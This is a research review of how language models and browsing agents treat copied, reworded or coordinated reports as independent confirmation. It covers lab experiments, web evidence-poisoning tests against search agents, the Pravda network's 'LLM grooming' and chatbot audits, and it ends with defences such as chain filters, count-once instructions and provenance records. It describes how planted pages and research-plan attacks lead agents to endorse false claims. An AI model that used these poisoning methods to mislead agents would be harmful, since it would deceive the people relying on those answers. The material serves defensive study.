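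Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop, because it still accepted 93% of the claims when the prompt contained three copies and seven reports on other subjects. Some of phi4's answers ran past the length limit and counted as rejections, but excluding them only raises its acceptance rate for ten copies from 50% to 61%.

Perhaps phi4 treated ten identical reports as suspicious. In another test, the three copies carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, which normally write their own stories. phi4 accepted only 55% of the claims in that test, and Gemini Pro's figure fell to 50%. But phi4 made almost no use of a note plainly identifying the reports as copies, so it is doubtful that the drop reflects an understanding of copying.

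Gemini Flash had a different weakness. It accepted 93% of the false claims after a single report, so further copies could raise that rate only slightly. Removing duplicates from the search results would do little to protect a model like this.

Gemini Pro looks fairly resistant to copies in the table, where its rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance, partly because the judges had to choose between "True" and "False". Copies had a larger effect on it when Metales and colleagues also allowed "Unsure". It then accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. phi4's acceptance rate rose from 33% after one report to 96% after three copies.

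Gemini Pro's stronger response to varied wording would be sensible if copyists always pasted. But copies can vary too, as the Apollo-9 articles did.

The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the experiment measures how easily reports persuade a judge rather than how well the judge detects lies. Reports were much less persuasive on familiar subjects. Three copies of a false claim that contradicted a well-known fact convinced phi4 24% of the time and Gemini Pro 16%. The same resistance made the judges reject most true updates to known facts, with three copies convincing phi4 only 20% of the time and Gemini Pro 11%.

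### Repeated text against a better source

Schuster and colleagues tested what happens when a more credible source disagrees with the repeated claim. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each came from a fictional government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. The researchers measured how much the sources' names changed the probability that a model would choose each answer. Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

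The researchers then put one government agency against social media users in three ways:

- Two users each posted the same table. Every model now favoured the users' answer, and the average preference shifted by 34 percentage points.
- One user posted the same table twice. The models again favoured the repeated answer, with a shift of 30 points.
- Two users' names appeared above a single table. The models kept favouring the government, and the shift was only 6 points.

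Preferring two users to one agency can be correct, because by the odds formula two independent users who are each right 65% of the time outweigh an agency that is right 75% of the time. But one user posting twice, who is still only one source, had almost the same effect as two users. Naming two users above one table had little effect, though it should count for as much as two separate tables. The models were therefore responding mainly to the repeated text, which is closer to the illusory truth effect than to a miscount of sources.

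Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Extra training worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it reduced the small model Gemma 3 4B's bias towards repeated text by up to 79%.

A search tool that cuts one long page into four results may make the page more persuasive to a language model, even though nobody has copied anything. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models four 40-word passages from one document, all supporting the same answer, either as one record or as four. The words and their order were the same, but splitting the passages into four records raised the probability of that answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. When the passages came from four separate documents, merging them into one record lowered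 it by 9 to 32 points. The effects kept the same direction in a stricter test, in which both versions had six slots and equal length.

Liu and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that seem to disagree about repetition. Naphade found that several rewordings of a single argument could outweigh distinct supporting documents. Ross and colleagues found that duplicates and rewordings barely helped models answer correctly, while varied documents helped a lot. Both findings can be true, because Naphade measured how far repetition could sway a model between competing arguments, while Ross and colleagues measured how often models answered correctly when nobody was trying to mislead them.

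### Recognising a shared origin and using it

A model might count copies as confirmations because it can't detect that they share an origin, or because it detects this but doesn't use the information. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios to try to separate these causes.

The researchers first tested how the model used sources' past records. They gave it two sources that disagreed, one right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. In separate requests, they asked which source had the better record and which answer the model would choose. They then swapped the records and changed nothing else. A reader with no other information should follow the better record, so the swap should reverse the choice.

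Many models recognised the better record almost every time, but they differed in whether they followed it. Qwen3.8-27B identified it in 99.5% of cases, yet the swap never changed its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified it every time and always changed its choice to match.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of independence in the same way. In one version of a scenario, the reports came from one original record, such as a photograph or log, and in the other they came from separate records. The score is the change in how often the model chose a given answer, and it ranged from about 0 to 70 percentage points. The table gives scores for three of the models on the main test and a separate one.

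| Model | Recognised the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence, main test | Effect of independence, separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 0.7 | 42.3 |

A model can score near zero even if it takes independence into account. Suppose it considers an answer 60% likely when two reports share a record and 90% likely when they don't. It chooses the same answer both times, so it scores zero. Other evidence can also settle the choice. GPT-6 Sol followed the sources' records so consistently that independence may have had little room to change its answers in the main test, which also varied those records. It scored 42.3 in the separate test, which compared two speakers relaying one record with two speakers relaying different records.

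A high score isn't necessarily good either, because the disputed scenarios had no correct answer. The scores measure how much independence changed a model's choices, but not whether that change was the right size.

In the separate test, repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choice by 2 points, adding another speaker who relayed the same record changed it by 6, and replacing the shared record with a separate record changed it by 59. This is nearly the opposite of phi4's behaviour in the judge experiment, but Qwen's scenarios described how each report had reached its speaker, whereas phi4 usually saw only outlets and text.

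How a prompt presents these facts also matters. When Zhang and colleagues restated the sources' records and other relevant facts after the scenario, without adding evidence, the effect of swapping records on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1 point to 26. A low score can therefore reflect the particular prompt as much as the model.

### Two papers from one trial

This problem arises in practice in medical research, where one clinical trial often produces several papers. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) note in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* that the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link papers from the same study and count the study once.

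In one of their examples, the claim is that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. The model starts with the main paper from the STRIVE trial. A later paper reanalyses that trial, and another reports a separate trial, ARISE. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 which of these two papers added independent evidence, it chose the ARISE paper in all ten attempts. In separate conversations, they gave it the main STRIVE paper and the later analysis and asked how well the evidence supported the claim. It marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts.

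GPT-5.5 did the same with two other treatments, making 15 mistakes in 15 attempts overall. It made no mistakes in 45 attempts at control cases that repeated the evidence exactly or added nothing. But it overcounted a second paper with a new title, new authors and new results, even though it could identify the shared trial and did so whenever the question was about the trial rather than migraines.

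The later STRIVE paper may add detail or correct a mistake, and Krishna and colleagues did not penalise models for using it. The error was to count it as a second trial, because anything unusual about STRIVE's patients or methods would affect both papers.

The sample is small. The original test of shared trials used three treatments, and repeating the same prompt five times shows only how stable an answer is. Two more treatments gave a similar result, with four mistakes in five attempts for each. GPT-5.5 stopped making these mistakes when told to group the papers by trial, but Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B did not.

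### When the prompt states the origin

Some strong models can weigh dependent reports almost perfectly if the prompt explains how the reports were produced. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. The prompt included enough information to calculate the correct probability: how reliable the reports were, how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another, and which reports copied or reworded others.

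Suppose each source's three reports always agree, each report is right 65% of the time, and the question starts at even odds. If all six reports are yes, they amount to only two pieces of evidence, and the probability of yes is 78%. A reader who counts six independent reports would put it at 98%.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave copies and rewordings almost exactly the right weight. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 did not, and when reports from the same source always agreed, its answers were typically at least 17 percentage points from the correct probability, about as far off as if it had counted every report as independent.

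The notes in the judge experiment gave the models much less information, and the results were worse. Llama and phi4 behaved much as they had without the note. Gemini Pro overcorrected. A note that three reports came from one source should have returned its acceptance rate to the 64% it had for a single report, but it accepted no claims, true or false. When it could answer "Unsure", it always did, so the note had mostly made it suspend judgement. A table listing each report's original source, with no instructions for using it, had nearly the same effect.

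Such a note can also be wrong. When Metales and colleagues showed Gemini Pro three differently worded reports and added that they were rewrites of one story, its acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. Someone could exploit this to make readers ignore a true story by falsely labelling independent reports as copies. But a false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance by any judge.

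Other claims about provenance can add weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weighted evidence by its stated source, even when nothing in the text proved the source was real. Anyone who controls the text can therefore falsely attribute evidence to a source that models trust. The judges may have ignored the false note because it was about how the reports were related and did not name a more trusted source.

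Shao and colleagues also describe a milder side effect in *Copies or Sources?*, an October 2026 study by Gao and colleagues. Statements about where reports came from could make documents that were in fact distinct count for less, but this divided the odds by only 1.04 to 1.13.

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how much work they left to the model. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, the prompt identified the copies, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. GPT-5.5 had to notice on its own that two papers came from one trial and that this mattered to the question. In most versions of the judge experiment, only identical wording revealed the copying, and rewording removed that clue. Model strength also matters, as the gap between Opus and Haiku shows. No study ran the same models on all these tasks, so it is unclear how today's strongest models would do without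 being told where the reports came from.

### Five readers of the same posts

Developers sometimes have several agents read the evidence and vote, but the agents' agreement can mislead in the same way as copies. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this with posts that were each true but arranged to suggest an unsupported conclusion.

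In one case, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the attack on Charlie Hebdo and later reported his death. All five agents concluded he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. In another, a count of 13 people appeared beside reports of a siege in a Sydney café, and three of five agents accepted that there were 13 hostages.

The study covered 1,090 rumours about six news events. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the suggested conclusion more than 65% of the time. A majority vote among five agents still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. When another model acted as judge, with access to the original posts and the five agents' reasoning, it accepted 57.7% to 69.5%.

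The agents worked separately, but they all read the same misleading posts, and each group of five was one model run five times. This probably explains much of their agreement, but Hu and colleagues did not test agents with separate evidence, so we can't tell from their study how much of the failure came from the shared posts.

Condorcet's theorem requires voters who are usually right as well as independent, so independence alone wouldn't have corrected the vote. If five agents each accept a false conclusion 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority accepts it 84% of the time. Separate evidence would have helped if it had made each agent less likely to be misled.

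Checking whether any single post directly supported the conclusion did help. Hu and colleagues built a program that flagged posts promoting a claim without such support, and they gave the agents its assessment. This raised the share of correct decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

Shared evidence can cause the same trouble even when nobody is trying to deceive. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examined models that looked for debt covenants, the conditions lenders attach to loans, in American companies' annual filings. The models read the same selected passages under the same rules. Counting the debt agreements attached to the filings raised every model's share of positive results by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but changed the disagreement rate between any two models by at most 0.3 points. An office that has a person review only the cases where the models disagree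 would hardly notice the change.

Models may also accept a mistake because it resembles one they would make. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models adopted a source's error more often when it matched a wrong answer they already found plausible than when an equally common error supported a different answer. One model's published mistake may therefore be especially convincing to similar models.

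## What happens when a browsing agent meets coordinated pages?

In most of these experiments, the models could read only the reports that researchers gave them. A browsing agent, a language model that searches the web and answers from what it finds, can look for more. If several pages praise an unfamiliar sunscreen, it can search for an independent test. If the praise is part of a coordinated campaign, the search protects the agent only if it leads to pages from outside that campaign.

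### Invented brands with growing apparent support

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Apollo-9 hoax. In its test, HAE-GEO, ten agents searched a private collection of 72,039 real web pages about eight kinds of product, from sunscreen to children's shoes. The researchers added five false pages for each of 154 invented brands. Each agent answered the same 120 questions in Chinese. Half asked for a recommendation or comparison, and half asked the agent to verify something. Searches returned only titles, addresses and dates, so the agent had to open a page to read it. It had to answer after at most ten rounds.

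The false pages came in three versions. The first contained only the claim that the brand was good. The second placed the same claim inside plausible guides, rankings and reviews. In the third, different kinds of page appeared to corroborate it. The brands, the claims and the number of false pages were the same in all three.

Bi and colleagues ran every agent with ordinary instructions and again with a warning to treat unfamiliar brands cautiously, verify important claims independently and watch for false corroboration. The table shows how often agents endorsed an invented brand after seeing it, first without the warning and then with it. Calling a brand "worth considering" counted as an endorsement.

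| Agent | Bare assertion | Plausible context | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% → 17% | 39% → 20% | 52% → 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% → 33% | 48% → 49% | 47% → 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 38% → 11% | 32% → 24% | 36% → 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53% → 27% | 68% → 37% | 65% → 48% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59% → 55% | 64% → 52% | 65% → 47% |
| Average of all ten | 43% → 29% | 48% → 36% | 51% → 39% |

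Each agent's figures seem to be based on about 60 cases per level, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance. But the warning clearly helped Kimi K3 a great deal and GPT-5.6 Sol hardly at all.

The warning also made agents check more. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a genuine page with information new to it. Agents did this in about 2% of cases without the warning and about 17% with it. Yet the warned agents' endorsement rate, pooled over all ten agents, rose from 28.6% for bare assertions to 36.3% for plausible context and 38.6% for apparent corroboration. Less checking can't explain this rise, because warned agents checked at about the same rate for every version of the false pages.

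Apparent corroboration doesn't account for the whole rise either. About three-quarters of it came with the plausible guides and reviews, before the pages seemed to support one another. The third version also used more official-looking pages, so apparent authority grew along with apparent agreement. The agents' scores for recognising evidence that was unverifiable or only seemed independent fell more steeply. GPT-5.5 assigned these scores on a scale from 0 to 2, and without the warning the average fell from 1.02 for bare assertions to 0.33 for apparent corroboration.

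HAE-GEO tests the effect of making pages look corroborated, but it gives every brand five false pages in every version, so we can't tell from the results whether one page would have worked as well or fifty would have worked better.

The researchers also looked at warned agents that had accepted an invented brand and then found independent evidence. Nine of 11 dropped the brand when the pages made bare assertions, six of nine in the plausible setting, and two of three under apparent corroboration. These 23 cases are far too few to show whether apparent corroboration makes agents slower to drop a brand. They also exclude GPT-5.6 Sol, because its records contained no intermediate text showing what it had accepted.

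For Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, Bi and colleagues compared the searching agent with a version that was given the text of the top pages from one search and had to answer at once. The searching agents endorsed fewer invented brands, even on questions where both versions had seen the false pages, but they were not reliably better at recognising what was wrong with the evidence. Switching on the two models' explicit reasoning cut endorsements by 9 to 20 percentage points. The warning made agents process about 25% more text per question and made their answers slightly less useful.

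### One misleading document or five

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, did vary the number of coordinated documents. They tested two open-source *deep research* agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, which run many searches and then write a long report. Each agent worked through 100 research tasks on three models. The researchers added documents supporting a false conclusion to the material the agents could search, and counted an agent as fooled only if its report endorsed that conclusion.

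None of the reports did when there were no false documents, but 54.7% did with one. The figure rose to 59.5% with two and 61.0% with three, then fell to 58.3% with five. Gemini Flash had behaved similarly as a judge of prepared reports, accepting most false claims after reading just one report.

Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models, including the three that ran the agents, all classified it as misleading when asked to check it. Yet those three models accepted the document's conclusion during a longer task. Similarly, GPT-5.5 could identify papers from the same clinical trial but still counted them twice.

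Other results suggest that a single page has little effect on an agent's report. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 3,520 research runs in a closed test environment and found that ordinary promotional pages had almost no effect on the agents' reports. An attack on the agents' research plans was more effective, making the attacker's product the top choice in 16% to 28% of reports. The researchers' defence labelled material by its source, but attackers could bypass it by using several sites together.

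Both sets of results can hold if extra pages do more to help a claim reach an agent than to persuade an agent that has already read one. Zhu and colleagues put their document where the agent was likely to find it, but a page on the open web has to compete for a place in the search results. Suppose each false page has an independent 10% chance of turning up in an agent's searches, and an agent that reads at least one adopts the claim 55% of the time, however many it reads. One page then succeeds 5.5% of the time, and ten pages succeed 36% of the time.

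A false page's influence also depends on what the agent reads afterwards. When Zhu and colleagues introduced a false document before the research began, 40.5% of reports adopted its conclusion. When they introduced it just before the agent wrote its report, 85.5% did. For WebThinker alone, the figures were 27.7% and 87.7%. Later searches apparently bring in other material that displaces a lone false page. If coordinated pages also appear in those searches, the agent finds much less of that other material.

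A single page can have the same effect as many coordinated pages if it keeps appearing in an agent's searches. Luo and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, in which a single altered page of user-written content appeared in 57% to 76% of research runs and in the citations of 38% to 51% of reports. The effect seems to depend on the share of an agent's searches in which the false material appears, whether that material is on one page or fifty. This explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test, since neither Zhu and colleagues nor Bi and colleagues varied that share.

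Gemini Deep Research is a partial exception. The researchers couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files. The agent adopted the false conclusion 27% of the time with one document and 54% with three, and further documents made little difference. It may have been responding to the number of sources, or three documents may have given it more material to use. Adoption fell from 54% to 8% when the three documents came from institutions of low standing.

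Checking a claim within the same polluted collection risks confirming a falsehood. Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow, separately and together: a prompt that told the agent to verify evidence, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. With no defence, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. Using both defences reduced this to 15% in the best case but left it at 62% for Intern-S1-Pro, slightly worse than either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same material as the first agent, so it may have found the false document again and taken it as confirmation.

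### A ready-made answer against the records

A single false page can mislead an agent on its own if no other page answers the question directly. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks in which the agent has to work out the answer from several records. In one task, the agent must find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Certificate dates and delivery schedules together point to Brindle Components, and so does a separate set of payment and gate records. No genuine document states which supplier met both conditions, but the researchers added one false trade-magazine review that named Orison Fabrication.

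GPT-5.4 got 82% of the tasks right with only the genuine records, but 16% after the researchers added one false summary per task. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 96% to 26%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 89% to 1%.

In the run that the researchers examined closely, GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one genuine record on every task, along with the false summary. But it stopped sooner, after 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1, and collected a complete set of records on only 16 tasks, compared with 45 when there was no false summary. When the researchers gave it all the records at once, along with the false summary, it got 91 of the 100 tasks right.

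Two sets of records agreed with each other and contradicted the summary, but an agent that stopped before finishing either set had only the summary's answer to consider, so counting sources carefully wouldn't have helped. A general instruction to verify raised GPT-5.4's score in that run from 12 to 28. Instructions to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised it to 67, though the researchers had written these for this particular trap.

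The agent also did better when a source stated the right answer directly. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that did this, the agent's score rose from 12 to 63. On tasks it could otherwise solve, the rate at which it gave the false answer fell from 84% to 36%. On the open web, news reports and fact-checks often provide such direct answers.

### The Pravda network

The best-studied field case is Pravda, a Russian network of websites separate from the newspapers of that name. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, put its 2024 output at 3.6 million articles. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), its 150 or so sites only republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The millions of articles are therefore copies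 of far fewer originals. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming".

Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Shumlianskyi (2025), in *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*, reports that the test covered 15 false stories, and that the chatbots refuted them in 48% of answers and gave no answer in 18%.

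A second audit, published in October 2025 as *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. On 22 April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used such a link to support a false claim, but about a third of the other answers with Pravda links presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

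Alyukov and colleagues blame *data voids*, which are topics on which a search finds little reliable material. Three of their questions concerned well-known claims that reputable media had debunked, five came from NewsGuard's report and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. Of the 34 links to Pravda, 14 appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 in answers to obscure questions about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. One of NewsGuard's questions, about whether Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, produced no links to Pravda, according to the study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025).

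The 416 answers mostly repeat the same 13 questions, and three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict each time a question was repeated, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The study's explanation also competes less with NewsGuard's than the study's title suggests. A network that copies every story into dozens of languages is likely to have the only page on some of those stories, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids deliberately.

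The same month, Nordic fact-checkers put 12 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and Danish. The chatbots mostly recognised the propaganda, according to Källkritikbyrån's *Så infiltrerar ryska propagandasidor AI-chattbottar i Norden* (2025). But when asked in Danish whether a Dane had died in an attack on a Ukrainian aviation school, Copilot answered yes and gave the Danish Pravda site as its only source. Denmark's defence minister had publicly denied the story in January, so a better source existed, and Copilot either didn't find it or didn't use it.

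Obscure false claims continued to fool chatbots. Euronews (2025) reported that six chatbots repeated as fact a fabricated story that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Several of the chatbots linked to Pravda sites.

### Why the audits disagree

Later audits went beyond Pravda. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested how often four chatbots drew on Russian state media. They did so in nearly one answer in five, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. Euronews (July 2026) covered an audit by the think tank Demos of claims from another pro-Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. The same month, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and published the results in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR,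 2026).

| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, early 2025 | 15 false stories from Pravda | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, each asked eight times per chatbot | 5% supported the claim |
| Källkritikbyrån, April 2025 | 12 questions in four languages | Mostly recognised propaganda |
| The Insider on the 2025 state-media audit | 300 questions in five languages | Nearly 20% cited Russian state-controlled outlets |
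| Euronews on the 2026 Demos audit | 50 false narratives | 17% passed on the propaganda, 52% rejected it |
| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 false stories | About 75% debunked the claim |

These percentages measure different things. An answer can cite a state broadcaster without repeating a falsehood, since it may cite the broadcaster to refute it. Alyukov and colleagues counted a failure only when the chatbot confirmed the claim. NPR credited only answers that challenged the claim from the start and reached the right conclusion, so its remaining 25% includes muddled answers. Meta AI, for example, repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

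The wording of the questions matters at least as much. In NewsGuard's April 2026 test, the French chatbot Le Chat repeated false claims in French in one of ten answers to innocent questions, seven of ten when the question assumed the claim was true, and nine of ten when the request imitated someone trying to spread it. Half of NPR's questions were neutral and half assumed the false story, so its result also depends on that mix.

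Auditors can also test only false stories that somebody has already noticed. NewsGuard had fact-checked all 15 stories in the NPR test, and other outlets had probably covered some of them. Stories that nobody has checked are the most likely to fall into a data void, and such tests leave them out. However, most people never ask about these stories. A Google spokesperson told NPR that such queries were "rare" and not representative of normal use.

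The laboratory and field results are easier to reconcile with each other than the audits are. HAE-GEO's brands didn't exist, so no honest reviewer could have written about them. Many of the Pravda stories, by contrast, had prominent denials. When NPR's testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise. NPR also found that chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce, as *DRNOISE* would predict.

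None of this shows how much Pravda gains from its volume, because auditors could not vary the number of pages behind a claim and repeat the question, as Zhu and colleagues did. The copies do make the network harder to block. Källkritikbyrån found that ChatGPT refused to link to the original Pravda addresses but linked to newer ones. The Decoder reported that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and used the network's posts on VK, a Russian social platform, instead. However, both April audits found Copilot still linking to Pravda sites.

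## How should a browsing agent count its sources?

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop an agent from counting copies and coordinated pages as separate confirmations. We can compare them using one example.

Suppose someone asks a browsing agent whether a cheap new water filter removes lead. Few such filters do, so the claim starts at odds of 1 to 20, or about 5%. The agent finds fourteen pages saying that this one works. Nine reprint or reword the maker's press release, three draw on one thread in a home-improvement forum, and two are by people who tested their own tap water. If each origin is right 65% of the time, each one multiplies the odds by 1.86.

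If the agent counts pages, it multiplies by 1.86 fourteen times and ends with odds of 290 to 1, or 99.7%. If it counts origins, it multiplies only four times, and the probability is 37%. The maker might also be behind all four origins. If there is a 5% chance of this, the formula for a single hidden author gives a factor of:

[0.05 + 0.95 × 0.65⁴] ÷ [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.35⁴] = 3.4

The probability is then about 15%. Most of the drop comes from tracing fourteen pages to four origins, so an agent should start there.

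### Showing one report per chain

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales and colleagues tested a filter that does this tracing before the model reads anything. It groups reports that look like copies into chains and passes on only the earliest report in each. It finds copies with the two tests that the researchers had tried on news articles, one for shared five-word runs and one for shared names and figures.

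They inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles and asked two small models which claims to accept. They gave the models only the outlet's name and the sentence containing the claim. The table shows how often the models accepted each kind of claim with all the reports and with only one per chain.

| Kind of claim | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False, in reprinted articles | 57% → 9% | 56% → 7% |
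| False, in articles reworded by a model | 67% → 14% | 62% → 9% |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67% → 34% | 62% → 25% |
| False, from two colluding outlets | 62% → 61% | 30% → 30% |
| True | 51% → 49% | 34% → 24% |

The first row overstates how well the filter works, because the researchers had found those reprints with the same text-matching program they were testing. The rows on reworded articles don't have this problem.

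The filter did nothing against colluders, because the two outlets carried different articles and there was no copy to remove. With the filter, Llama also accepted almost a third fewer true claims, because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too. In the test with colluders, it accepted as many false claims as before, so their share of all the claims it accepted rose from 23% to 30%.

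Every copy the filter misses looks like a new source. If the filter catches 92% of copies and misses the rest independently, at least one of ten copies will get through 57% of the time. In practice, the misses clustered. When phi4 reworded each of 20 articles ten times, at least one rewrite got through for 15% of the articles, compared with the 46% expected if the misses were independent.

Counting chains can't replace judgement either. A rule that accepted any claim with two chains behind it rejected the half of true claims that had only one origin, and accepted 99% of the colluders' lies. The filter also doesn't help much if the model accepts claims too easily. In an earlier simulation, it reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance of copied lies only from 75% to 65%, because that model usually accepted a claim after one report.

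### Telling the model to count each source once

A simpler remedy is to leave all the reports in the prompt and tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tried this on their questions that had six reports, three from each of two sources, and a prompt with all the figures needed to calculate the correct probability. Each report was right 65% of the time.

If a source's reports are independent, three that agree count as three. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, they count as 1.7 independent reports, because the second adds about half a report and the third adds less than a fifth. They count as 1.3 if the correlation is 0.6, and as 1.0 if they are fully dependent.

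The instruction was to use only the earliest report from each source. This is right when reports from the same source are fully dependent on each other, and too cautious otherwise. If all six reports are independent and support a claim that starts at even odds, a model that follows the instruction will answer 78% when the correct answer is 98%.

The table shows how far two models' estimates typically were from the correct probability, in percentage points, before and after the models received the instruction. The distances are root mean squares, calculated from the squared errors that Shao and colleagues report.

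| Correlation within a source | Worth of three agreeing reports | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | about 0 → 21 | 12 → 21 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | about 0 → 15 | 14 → 16 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | about 0 → 11 | 15 → 11 |
| 1 | 1.0 | about 0 → 0 | 18 → 3 |

Opus already weighed the reports correctly, so the instruction could only make its results worse. GPT-6.1 Sol gave nearly the same results. Haiku tended to overcount, and the instruction helped it only when the reports were close to copies.

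The instruction can improve a model's answers even when the model doesn't follow it, so checking compliance doesn't show whether the instruction helps. GPT-6 Luna usually stayed too close to the starting probability. When the reports were independent, the instruction reduced its typical error from 28 points to 25. Yet in the 415 cases where the rule called for an answer different from the starting probability, Luna gave the rule's answer only once.

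Taking the majority answer of each source's three reports, instead of keeping only the earliest, would cut the rule's average squared error on independent reports by more than half. Keeping the earliest also gives an advantage to whoever publishes first.

Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, in which they told the model that copies and rewordings add nothing, that other reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid both mistakes. The note did almost no harm to any of the four main models, but it helped little. At full dependence, it reduced Haiku's typical error only from 18 points to 17.

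All this assumes that the model knows how reliable and how dependent the reports are, but an agent on the web usually has to estimate both. When a further test left the exact figures out of the prompt and described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the correct probability in 319 of 998 cases, compared with all 998 when it had the figures. The researchers recommend running each model with and without the instruction on questions with known answers, and keeping the instruction only if the answers improve.

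Instructions about reliability also have uneven effects. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen models an organised record of the evidence, then added an explicit principle for weighing it. Adding the principle made the two larger models' choices depend more on which source had the better past record, by 39 and 47 percentage points, but the smallest model showed no comparable change.

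### What a record of origins can prove

An agent can count origins only if it knows what they are. Bara distinguishes several levels of provenance information, starting with no information beyond the reports themselves.

A verified list of origins would show that nine of the fourteen pages go back to the press release, but not how much the ninth page adds to the first eight. For that, the agent needs a derivation record, which lists what each writer used. A page made only from pages the agent has already counted deserves no further weight. But if one of the nine reporters also called a chemist, the record would show that the article contains something new.

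With a full model of dependence, the agent would also know how strongly the writers' errors were correlated. It could then calculate the probability, as the models did in the tests with six reports. This is the most useful kind of information and the hardest to get, because someone has to measure or assume those correlations.

A record can show that two reports are linked, but even a complete record can't prove that they are independent. The two people who tested their tap water may never have met and may have used separate samples, but if both bought the same faulty test kit, they could make the same mistake. Bara's examples are separate sensors disturbed by the same noise and documents that share a source nobody recorded.

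Records can also be false. If agents give more weight to separate origins, the filter's maker has a reason to hide that it wrote the forum posts. A language model asked only to reword the press release may also correct or extend it from what it learned in training. The new page is then not quite a copy, and any error the model adds may appear on other pages it wrote. A useful record would therefore include the model as well as the documents.

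When engineers don't know how sensor readings depend on each other, they combine them using cautious rules such as covariance intersection. This rule avoids overconfidence whatever the correlation between two estimates, but it wastes information when they are independent.

### Judging each page separately

Other defences try to limit how much any one page can influence the answer. They come from research on *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a model answers from documents found by a search. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposed dividing the retrieved passages into groups, getting a separate answer from each group and combining the answers. A few false passages can then spoil only a few of those answers.

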